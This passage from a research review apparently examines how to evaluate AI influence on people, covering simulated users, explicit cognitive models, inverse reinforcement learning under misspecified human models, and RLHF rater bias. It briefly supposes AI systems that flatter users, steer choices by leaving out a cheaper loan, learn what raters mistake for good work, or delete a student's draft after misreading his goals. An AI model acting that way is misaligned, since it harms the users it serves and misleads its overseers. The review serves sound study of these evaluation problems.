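Namazova and colleagues raise the related problem that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than producing a realistic series of choices. For example, a person might play two slot machines for 100 rounds. Halfway through, the other machine becomes the better one, and she switches to it a few rounds later. A rule that she will repeat her last choice gets 98 of the 99 predictions right. But if the same rule is used to generate all the choices after the first, it stays on the original machine to the end and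 never produces the switch that the experiment was designed to study.

When Centaur played a task like this by itself, it adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never adapted. The original Llama predicted people's choices less well but behaved more realistically. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur's choices didn't show this pattern, although its training had included both kinds of task.

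These results are inconclusive. The target in the first task was a simulated learner, so that comparison involved no human data. For the second task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur and people had about the same average reward and similar values of a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from round to round. A simulated player can match people's averages without reproducing these changes. An evaluator would need it to reproduce them, because in a persuasive conversation the AI's next message depends on the person's last reply.

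Some critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it produces wildly implausible behaviour under simple changes to an experiment, and a news report in Science (2025) mentions that it can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. Memory limits also matter for influence, because a person talking to a fact-heavy chatbot will have forgotten many of its claims by the end of the conversation.

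### Using Centaur to find explicit models

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explicit model. In the experiment they chose, people decided between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings of each from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people were picking the product with more positive ratings and using the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers wrote this as a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority.

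So they replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average. Each positive rating counts as

σ × (expert's weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

where the experts' weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and σ measures how much a person cares about reliability. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.25σ, so people with σ above 0.8 lean towards A and the rest lean towards B. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, the tie-breaking formula scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7. In this comparison the researchers fitted the explicit models to each person separately, and the best one no longer trailed Centaur at all.

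*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply to the critics. Three of its authors helped build Centaur, and Younes Strittmatter co-wrote the critique with Namazova. Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur sometimes departs from human behaviour, but argue that a simulator can be wrong in many ways and still help researchers choose between theories.

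To test this, they automated the whole search. AI agents started with two theories of how people choose between products and designed experiments to tell them apart. Centaur simulated the participants, and the agents then rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people and found mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034. Take-The-Best, a classic rule that decides by the most reliable rating on which the products differ, had an error of 0.110. Theories that the same procedure had found using human participants had an error as low as 0.018, but they were developed on those same ten experiments.

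If we treat Take-The-Best as the naive rule and 0.018 as the lowest achievable error, the better theory has a completeness of 97%. This figure overstates how good the theory is, because Take-The-Best did poorly here and nobody has shown that 0.018 is the limit.

This is good evidence that Centaur can help find explicit models of people, but it doesn't show that Centaur can measure influence well. A simulator used to choose between theories has to be right only where they disagree, while one used to estimate influence has to get the size of the effect right. The product task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses, because it resembled tasks in the training data, gave no feedback, and made each choice independent of the last. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move away from the training data. A conversation with a new chatbot is very different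 from that data, and Binz and colleagues list social psychology among the fields they still want to add.

A language model can also write explicit models without using Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model proposes cognitive models as short programs. These programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted models. Explicit models may have performed worse before partly because people had to write them one at a time.

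### Unfamiliar situations

The usual argument for explicit models is that they should predict better when the situation changes. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, by Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, tested this on predictions of the sure sum that a person considers as good as a given gamble. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted better than standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same source, but the economic models did better when the data came from different sources.

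Suppose people value a gamble at about 80% of its average payout but like to answer in round numbers. A flexible method trained on prizes up to £20 learns the rounding as well, so in that range it predicts answers better than a formula that includes only the 80% discount. For a 50% chance of £100, the formula predicts £40. A decision tree, a common flexible method, can return only an average of answers in its training data, so it predicts somewhere near the £8 that people gave for a 50% chance of £20. The formula does better here because people discount the larger prize in the same way, and the formula has a separate term for that discount.

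Centaur, however, still predicted people's choices when Binz and colleagues moved from two slot machines to three, while the explicit model failed. This is probably because they took the explicit model's constants from a single similar experiment, while Centaur was trained on 160. Some of those had more than three machines, so the new task fell between tasks in Centaur's training data. Like the Boltzmann model in the gem and spelling puzzles, the explicit model also kept the same structure across tasks but needed different constants, and a readable equation doesn't transfer if its constants have to change with every task.

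Namazova and colleagues found that an explicit model beat Centaur on a task outside Centaur's training, a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. But the researchers had fitted the explicit model to data from that test, so the task was new only to Centaur.

On present evidence, neither kind of model is generally better at predicting what people do in new situations. A model with separate parts should do better when the new situation changes only one part. For instance, an investor who moves from small stakes to large ones may remain just as sceptical of chatbots. Such a model will do worse if the new situation changes how people think, and a person's scepticism about investments may be a poor predictor of her scepticism about health.

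A cognitive model's structure doesn't have to make it less accurate on familiar data. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modelled people's judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their models first pass each feature of a patient through its own learned rule, then combine the results with a fixed formula. One such formula is the Bradley-Terry rule, which for two options is the same as Boltzmann choice with beta = 1. The learned rules can represent mental shortcuts, such as giving a patient one extra point for having children, regardless of how many. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person who used this shortcut would choose a parent over an otherwise identical patient without children 73% of the time, and would be indifferent between a parent of one and a parent of three. A model that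 scored patients by their number of children would wrongly predict a preference between those two parents.

These models matched or surpassed the accuracy of earlier ones, which shows that readable rules can describe people's preferences well. But no AI was trying to change the judgements studied, so the result doesn't show how those preferences respond to persuasion.

### Language models that play the user

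Most simulated users in AI testing are ordinary language models with a persona. Two research groups compared them with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Testing with most general-purpose models overstated the agent's performance.

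Differences in how people and simulated users behaved may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong they tried another approach instead of complaining. The agent succeeded *less* often with the four models fine-tuned to act like users or people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions.

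They also combined several measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a similarity score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0. Comparing one group of people with another gave 92.7, which serves as a noise ceiling. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. When the researchers described the known differences between simulated and real users in GPT-5-mini's prompt and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

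Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues used a similar question about future use to measure the appeal of sycophantic chatbots. Ratings from a simulated user with this bias could indicate an attachment that real people don't feel.

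Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users can both overestimate and underestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They chose 18 shopping tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. The average with American participants was similar, at 45.2%, but the rates at a given level of difficulty typically differed by 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success, and 30.8% of the time on tasks with 0%.

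Luck may explain part of the surprising result for the tasks with the lowest simulated success rates. The researchers sorted tasks using five simulated runs each, and a task that the agent solves one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks, because the agent's average across all the shopping tasks with this simulated user was higher, at 67.8%.

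The errors also depended on who the real user was. For speakers of Standard American English, average success was 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated figure, and the typical error was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, average success was 39.4% and the typical error was 20.3 points. Among people over 55, success rates for the two groups differed by 19 points. Changing the model that played the user, while keeping the agent the same, changed success by up to 9 points, so a result from one simulated user partly reflects which model the evaluator chose.

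These studies measured whether an agent completed a task, not whether it changed anyone's mind, but the way the errors cancelled is still a concern for evaluating influence. A simulated population could reproduce a chatbot's average persuasive effect while misjudging the people who are hardest or easiest to persuade.

### Too rational and too easily led

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict or imitate people's choices between gambles. They report that the models' answers were closer than people's actual choices to expected value theory, which says that people pick the gamble with the highest average payout. If an AI influences people by exploiting their arithmetic mistakes, testing it on simulated users like these would underestimate the AI's influence.

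Language models can also be much more suggestible than people. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared the two using a game in which players choose a basket of hidden prizes and can pay to look at individual prizes first. A nudge is a change in how the options appear, such as marking one basket as the default. The game suits this comparison because an explicit, resource-rational model had already predicted how people play it and how they respond to nudges.

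Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, gives figures from the later journal version, which covers 14 models. When the game charged less to look at the wrong prizes, 57% of people followed the misleading cue, compared with 83% to 100% for most models. People accepted the default basket 88% of the time, and several models accepted it 99% to 100% of the time. People followed a randomly chosen suggestion 35% of the time if it came early and 25% if it came late. Many models followed early suggestions far more often than people did, but some followed late ones only 7% to 13% of the time.

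Because of that last reversal, an evaluator can't correct the models' reactions by dividing them by a fixed factor. The correction would have to change direction depending on the timing of the message.

The models were playing the game themselves, so this isn't a direct test of how well they imitate people. Still, examples of human play did little to fix their odd ways of searching. Models that spent more computation on reasoning behaved more like people, but they cost an estimated 30 to 100 times as much, which removes much of the point of using them as a cheap substitute for people.

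The absence of mental effort could partly explain why language models are both too rational and too easily led. People skip arithmetic because it takes effort, while a language model can readily multiply a prize by its probability. In the basket game, people treat looking as an expense and stop when they know enough, but some language models bought no information and others paid to reveal whole rows. In an explicit cognitive model, the researcher can set the penalty for looking and test it against what people do.

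### Choosing a stand-in, or combining them

| | Explicit model | Centaur | Language model with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | Needs something else to read the text | Reads text, but trained on experiments | Handles it fluently |
| Assumptions | An evaluator can read and change them | Hidden in the network | Visible in the prompt, which may not control the behaviour |
| Cost | Trivial to run, slow to design | About 24 hours on one processor for some 120,000 choices | Low per conversation, much higher with long reasoning |
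| Diversity of people | Adjustable, if someone has measured the differences | Mostly Western participants, with no data on age or personality | Any persona on request, but uniform manners and larger errors for some dialects |
| Known failures | Leaves out trust, emotion and much else | Leans on past choices and weak at acting alone | Too cooperative, too generous and erratic under nudges |

Only the persona can be used alone to evaluate a chatbot that talks freely, but it has the worst record on the behaviour that matters. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The report should state whether the agents ranked the same with people as with simulators. This approach also makes sense for evaluating influence, provided that the human sample includes the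 groups the simulator simulates worst.

The other option is to use a language model for the text and an explicit model for the beliefs. Moore, Goodman and colleagues' target for claims about social media already works this way, although its error was hardly smaller than that of targets without belief equations. Language and equations meet in two places in such a hybrid, and evaluators can test each separately.

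When the simulated person speaks, her words have to match the beliefs and motives in the equations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*. They gave a simulated character a hidden motive, such as wanting to undermine a colleague, and had a language model act out several scenes. In 97% of 300 simulations, a majority of ten human raters identified the motive correctly. So a language model can turn a specified hidden state into behaviour that people read correctly. But as with the student at the food trucks, agreement among onlookers doesn't show that real people behave this way.

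Using a language model is riskier when the simulated person listens. The model has to turn the chatbot's argument into a number that the equations can use, such as how much more likely the argument is if the claim is true. Suppose the investor begins with a 40% belief that the risky fund is good. If real people treat an argument as 1.5 times as likely when the fund is good, she should end at 50%. If the language model is swayed as easily as the players in the basket game and gives a ratio of 3, she ends at 67%. The hybrid then overestimates the effect on her belief by 17 percentage points, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

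This error is easy to check for. Before running any simulated conversations, an evaluator can ask people how convincing they find a sample of arguments and compare their answers with the language model's ratings. The sample should include arguments from the AI under test, because a language model that agrees with people about ordinary arguments may still overrate those from a new chatbot.

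## Inferring what people want when the model of them is wrong

Even a perfect forecast of someone's behaviour would not show whether an AI had harmed her, because an evaluator would also have to know what she wanted. Suppose a model of a woman correctly predicts that a new chatbot in a phone app will raise the share of nights on which she stays up scrolling from 80% to 95%. The chatbot has helped her if she values the scrolling more than the lost sleep, but harmed her if she would rather have slept.

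Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, propose a definition of this kind of harm. An AI overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. They measure the damage as regret, the value to her of the best thing the AI could have done minus the value of what it did. The definition is very broad because, as they point out, it has no natural zero, so an AI that merely leaves someone with her ordinary bad habits also counts as overriding her. Using the definition also requires knowing her preferences. If she buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the purchase alone doesn't show whether the advert made her act against her wishes or changed them, so that she is now sensibly pursuing new ones.

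Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Given some behaviour, it searches for a reward function (a way of scoring outcomes) that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for behaviour that earns a high score under a given reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the inverse problem to revealed preference in economics and distinguishes two uses for it. An engineer who wants to copy a skilled driver only needs the copy to drive well, so the inferred goals don't have to be the driver's real ones. They do have to be real if they are used to judge whether a person got what she wanted.

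Either way, the method needs a behavioural model, a rule for how a person with given goals would act. Skalse and Abate argue that this model will always be somewhat wrong, because building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions in fields such as cognitive science, behavioural psychology and artificial intelligence.

### Scrolling and sleep

Suppose that before the chatbot arrives, the woman picks scrolling over sleep on 80% of nights. Under the Boltzmann rule with beta = 1, scrolling is worth ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 more to her than sleep, the natural logarithm of her odds of scrolling.

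Now add a pull of 2 towards whatever is rewarding immediately. The pull affects what she does, but it isn't part of what either option is worth to her:

(scrolling + 2) − sleep = 1.39

scrolling − sleep = −0.61

In the model with the pull, sleep is worth 0.61 more than scrolling. Both models fit her behaviour perfectly. If the chatbot raises her scrolling to 95% of nights without changing the value of either option, she is 0.21 a night better off under the plain Boltzmann model and 0.09 a night worse off under the model with the pull.

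Giving her a different choice might help tell the two models apart, but watching her for another year would not. Suppose she has to decide at lunchtime whether the app will lock itself that night. Neither option is immediately rewarding at lunchtime, so the pull disappears. The plain model predicts that she will still choose scrolling 80% of the time, and the model with the pull predicts 35%.

This test could also mislead, because she might want to feel rested but wrongly believe that five hours' sleep is enough. She would then choose scrolling at lunchtime too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that we can only partly infer an agent's beliefs about the world, as well as its goals, from its behaviour.

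In the plain model, by contrast, a wrong beta doesn't change the verdict. Scrolling is worth 2.77 more at beta = 0.5 and 0.69 more at beta = 2, so she prefers it in both cases. But in the model with the pull, lowering beta to 0.5 changes the difference from −0.61 to 2.77 − 2 = +0.77, which reverses the verdict again. Once the model includes a bias, the evaluator also has to get the amount of randomness roughly right.

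### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right answer

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle fails as a way to infer what people want from their behavior. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which includes her biases and turns her goals into actions. They also suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so the failure can't come from a lack of data. The argument has four premises.

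1. Any goals fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The planner could ignore her goals and simply list what she does. She could then love sleep, hate it or not care.
2. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Every fitting pair has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. Adding a few lines to that description produces a person who wants nothing and acts as she does anyway, or a person whose only wish is to do exactly what she does.
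3. Reversing both halves of a pair gives another pair that is about as simple and fits just as well. A woman who seeks sleep competently behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid sleep and gets it wrong every time.
4. The pair that most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for something, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine.

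So an observer who looks only for simplicity will tend to settle on an absurd pair, and can't tell the reasonable pair from its opposite. In one example of how natural the opposite can look, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he will win.

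The first three premises are mathematical results, provided that the programming language used to measure simplicity can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that a reasonable account of human goals and biases is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If that behaviour comes from goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, its shortest description may already contain both, and the absurd pairs would then have slightly longer descriptions. This objection doesn't affect the third premise, which is the most troubling for a verdict of harm because it turns harm into benefit.

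### Shared assumptions and direct questions

People make these inferences about one another all the time, and often agree. For example, they assume that a friend who missed a train wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people could not have learned them from observation alone. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple normative assumptions can single out a reasonable reward function.

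This reply is workable for an evaluator, who can state the assumption ("a pull towards immediate reward is a mistake, not a preference") and let others dispute it. But a widely shared assumption can still be wrong, and people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Evaluators in different countries could therefore reach different verdicts from the same chat logs.

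Asking her what she wants would help, but her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it takes another model. She may say that she wants more sleep because it sounds responsible. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people describe their own values. AI influence adds a further difficulty, because a chatbot that changes what she wants will also change what she says she wants. If the evaluator asks her only afterwards, she may approve of the chatbot's influence because it has already changed what she wants.

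It makes sense to ask her what she prefers before she uses the AI, and to compare her answer with what she does. Wanting to sound responsible would bias her answer against scrolling, while being unable to put the phone down would bias her behavior toward it. If she says at lunchtime that she prefers scrolling and then scrolls at midnight, the plain model becomes much more believable.

### Learning how people go wrong

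Another reply is to have a computer learn people's biases by observing them in many different situations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated people who moved around grids in which some squares were good and others bad. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged how likely they were to slip. A neural network had to learn how they planned and infer how much they valued each square. The researchers then used the inferred values to plan a route and measured how much of the available reward it would actually earn.

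Behaviour on many grids wasn't enough to infer what people wanted, because of the reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's third premise. For simulated people who planned perfectly, one version of the network predicted 72% of their moves on new layouts, but the values it inferred earned only 3% of the reward. The researchers then tried a version that they first trained on perfect planners, which amounts to assuming that people are fairly competent. It predicted only 64% of moves, but its inferred values earned 88% of the reward. An evaluator who picked the network with the higher predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

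The researchers also tried showing the network some tasks in which it knew the person's goals. The table gives the average reward earned for six kinds of simulated people who always took the move that seemed best to them, and for six matching kinds who chose with Boltzmann noise.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes people are optimal | 96% | 48% |
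| Network, assumes people are optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns biases after a head start from perfect planners | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learns biases from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning people's biases helps little compared with what is lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They base this on simulated people who planned perfectly, for whom the exact planner earned 98% of the reward and the learning networks about 87%. Their full results favor learning more, because the exact planner earned less than half of the reward when people's choices were noisy, as real people's are. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that allowed for noise, which they didn't report.

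*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the approach further by using tasks with known goals to learn to infer goals directly from behaviour, without an explicit model of how people act. This suits tasks in which a researcher can set the goal, such as finding the cheapest flight, but a researcher can't tell someone how much to value her sleep. The mistakes she makes when booking flights may also differ from those she makes when deciding whether to go to bed, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that people have the same biases across tasks.

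### How wrong can the model be?

If every model of a person is somewhat wrong, it matters a lot whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this.

θ* is what the person really values, and θ̃ is what the observer infers she values. π* is how she really acts, and π̃ is the observer's model of how she acts. The gap between π* and π̃ is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which is zero when they match.

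The discouraging theorem applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any ε above zero, however small, there is a possible person for whom

D(π* ‖ π̃) < ε in every situation, but ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of values

So an almost perfect model of a person can still lead to a very wrong inference about what they want. Hong and colleagues prove this by inventing a person with a strong habit of taking exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. The habit covers such narrow ranges of actions that it barely changes her behaviour overall, but the observer doesn't know about it and explains the recorded actions by attributing the wrong values to her. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right, since her habit has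 to match the recorded data.

The encouraging theorem says that, averaged over the data the observer might collect,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the expected error. This requires both the person and the model to be strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the probability of each action always curves downwards by at least an amount c as the person's values change. When c is small, quite different values explain the person's actions almost equally well, and the bound is loose.

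The scrolling example shows that the bound is useful when an evaluator's model is nearly right, but not when it leaves out a strong bias. Suppose that the difference in value between scrolling and sleep lies between −2 and 2, and that the observer uses the plain Boltzmann model. If her real pull towards immediate reward is only 0.1, the divergence is about 0.0008 and c is about 0.10. The bound on the squared error is then 0.017, so the typical error is at most 0.13, and the real error is 0.1. If the pull is 2, the divergence is 0.42 and c falls to about 0.018, so the bound is about 48. But the squared error can't exceed 16 anyway, because no two values in the range are more than 4 apart, so the theorem guarantees nothing further.

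Log-concavity can fail. It normally holds because making an option more valuable makes people choose it more. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. It fails when the same action suits both low and high values but not those in between. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is around 5. Similarly, a student might avoid revising because the exam doesn't matter to her, or because it matters so much that she can't bear to think about it. A small mistake about how she handles fear could then switch the inference from one of these explanations to the other.

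Another test used data from 10 people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the players' steering. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled behaviour and used it in place of the real person. They then shifted the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, and the error in the inferred position shrank with no sudden jumps.

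This is reassuring but limited, because the model moved in a straight line towards the right answer. A psychologist who adds one bias at a time has no way to follow that line. Suppose guilt pushes the woman towards bed exactly as strongly as the phone pulls her away from it. The plain Boltzmann model then gets her preferences right by luck. Adding only the phone's pull makes the model more realistic, but it then gets her preferences wrong.

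Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of error. If one reward function scores scrolling 0.01 higher than sleep and another scores it 0.01 lower, the two are almost identical by squared distance but differ on which is better for her. They instead compare how reward functions rank different ways of behaving.

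By this measure, even a tiny error in some parts of the model can produce a very large error in the inference. An example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. A person's reward function might include a gain of 990 today and a loss of 1,000 tomorrow. If she values tomorrow at 99% of today, the two cancel out and don't affect her behaviour. If the observer assumes 98%, they leave a net gain of 10, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. The same paper confirms that the ordinary Boltzmann model, with no added bias, is robust to any error in beta.

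These are worst-case results over a huge range of reward functions, including some with enormous rewards that nobody would propose for a real person. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions could avoid some of the problem, as long as the true one is kept. An evaluator who asks only whether a woman prefers scrolling to sleep has already ruled out most of them, but the evaluator still has to know how strong the pull of scrolling is.

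### Knowing the kind of mistake

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulation that people's irrationality can make their wishes easier to infer, if the observer knows what kind of irrationality it is.

A perfectly rational person goes to bed every night whether sleep is worth slightly more than scrolling or vastly more, so her behaviour doesn't reveal how much more she values sleep. A Boltzmann chooser with beta = 1 goes to bed 52% of the time if sleep is worth 0.1 more and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more, so we can infer how much more she values sleep from how often she makes the mistake of staying up.

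Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over events. In small random environments, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about preferences than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed, but short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted drivers gave the observer about half of the information needed to tell which of four sets of preferences they had, compared with almost none for the far-sighted drivers.

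The benefit disappears if the observer assumes the wrong kind of irrationality. Treating a systematically biased person as a Boltzmann chooser harmed inference more than the differences between biases did. It could even be worse than not watching her at all, because the observer can become confident in a false conclusion. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because he misjudged how long it would take. An AI that assumed he was giving in to short-term pleasures could conclude that he enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

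Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knew the kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, often did better than one using the Boltzmann assumption. Knowing the kind of bias helps an evaluator estimate roughly what someone values, but it isn't always enough for a verdict. In the scrolling example, an evaluator who knows about the pull but puts its strength at 1 instead of 2 will still conclude that she prefers scrolling.

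These results all come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't test them on real people because nobody has independent access to what people want, and any method of finding out would depend on assumptions about people's biases.

Recent work models people's errors in more detail, but it too has been tested mainly in simulation. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who plans well but forgets, and so acts on outdated beliefs. Its method could recover the strength of a simulated person's memory from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour. The simulated people forgot in the way the model assumes, so the result shows that the strength of a bias can be measured once its kind is known. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets beta separately for each response, instead of using one value for a whole kind of situation.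 When most people make an error in some situation, the response of someone who avoids it can then still count.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what they like, as a new chatbot user may be. It assumes only that the learner's choices become, on average, about as good as the best fixed way of behaving would have been. An observer can then work out which action she likes best in each situation, but generally not how the other actions compare. For example, an evaluator could learn that a user likes talking to friends best, but not whether she prefers talking to a chatbot to being alone. Under stronger, Boltzmann-type assumptions, the observer can estimate those comparisons too, with an error that depends on how often the learner encounters each situation.

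### Options she never noticed

An observer can describe a person's reasoning correctly and still be wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

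Not all such errors do harm. In the paper's simulations, when the best option was both available to the person and on the observer's list, assuming too few options made results slightly worse on average, and assuming too many improved them by the same amount. Results were worst when the person's options and the observer's list only partly overlapped and the person didn't have the best option. The average loss was then 2.06 points and the largest 24.7, although the median was zero. In one case, the person had two bad routes across a field of lava and took the slightly less bad one. The observer's list contained that route and several better ones, so she seemed to have picked the worst route available, and the observer concluded that she liked lava.

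Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err towards assuming that a person considered many options, because this makes the most harmful kind of error less likely. Their peanut example shows the limits of that advice, since the robot went wrong by assuming that the shopper had considered more options than she had.

AI influence often works by changing which options people notice. Suppose a chatbot recommends two loans but leaves out a third that costs less than either, and the user takes the cheaper of the two. An evaluator who assumes she compared the whole market will infer that she doesn't mind paying extra, and will find no harm. This error is easier to avoid than most, because the evaluator usually has the conversation. The evaluator can check which loans the chatbot mentioned, and could ask the user before the conversation which ones she already knew about.

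### How much bias would reverse the verdict?

An evaluator can sometimes judge an AI's influence with hardly any inference about the person's goals. If a chatbot persuades someone to pay £20 more for an identical train ticket, the evaluator only has to assume that they would rather have kept the £20. But in the scrolling example, the evaluator has to decide how much of the person's behaviour reflects what they want.

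The evaluator can at least report the value of the pull at which the verdict changes. With beta fixed at 1, scrolling is better for her if the pull is below 1.39, and sleep is better if it is above. This is more useful than a single answer from a model that may be wrong, because readers can compare 1.39 with other evidence about the pull, such as her choices at lunchtime. If she understands the downsides of a late night and chooses scrolling less than half the time at lunchtime, the pull must be above 1.39. But the evaluator would need to observe many lunchtimes. If she chose scrolling on 7 days out of 20, her true rate could easily be 50%, whereas 35 days out of 100 would make that very unlikely.

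## Modelling the people who rate AI outputs

AI companies also have to infer what people want when they train chatbots on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two replies to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each reply, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. Developers usually assume that raters follow Boltzmann choice, so the more consistently raters pick one reply over another, the larger the gap between their scores.

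The chatbot therefore learns to produce whatever raters consistently mistake for good work. An explicit model of the rater could help by separating what she wants from what she believes the AI did.

### Errors that averaging leaves in

Suppose each rating is off by about one point at random, and raters also share a tendency to score confident replies 0.2 points too high. Averaging 10,000 ratings of a confident reply cuts the random error to about 0.01 points but leaves the 0.2-point bias unchanged.

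Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause a shared error of this kind. People who spend weeks labelling distressing material may come to prefer different replies. The reward model then learns an average over the states that raters were in:

P(A preferred) = average over rater states of P(A preferred | state)

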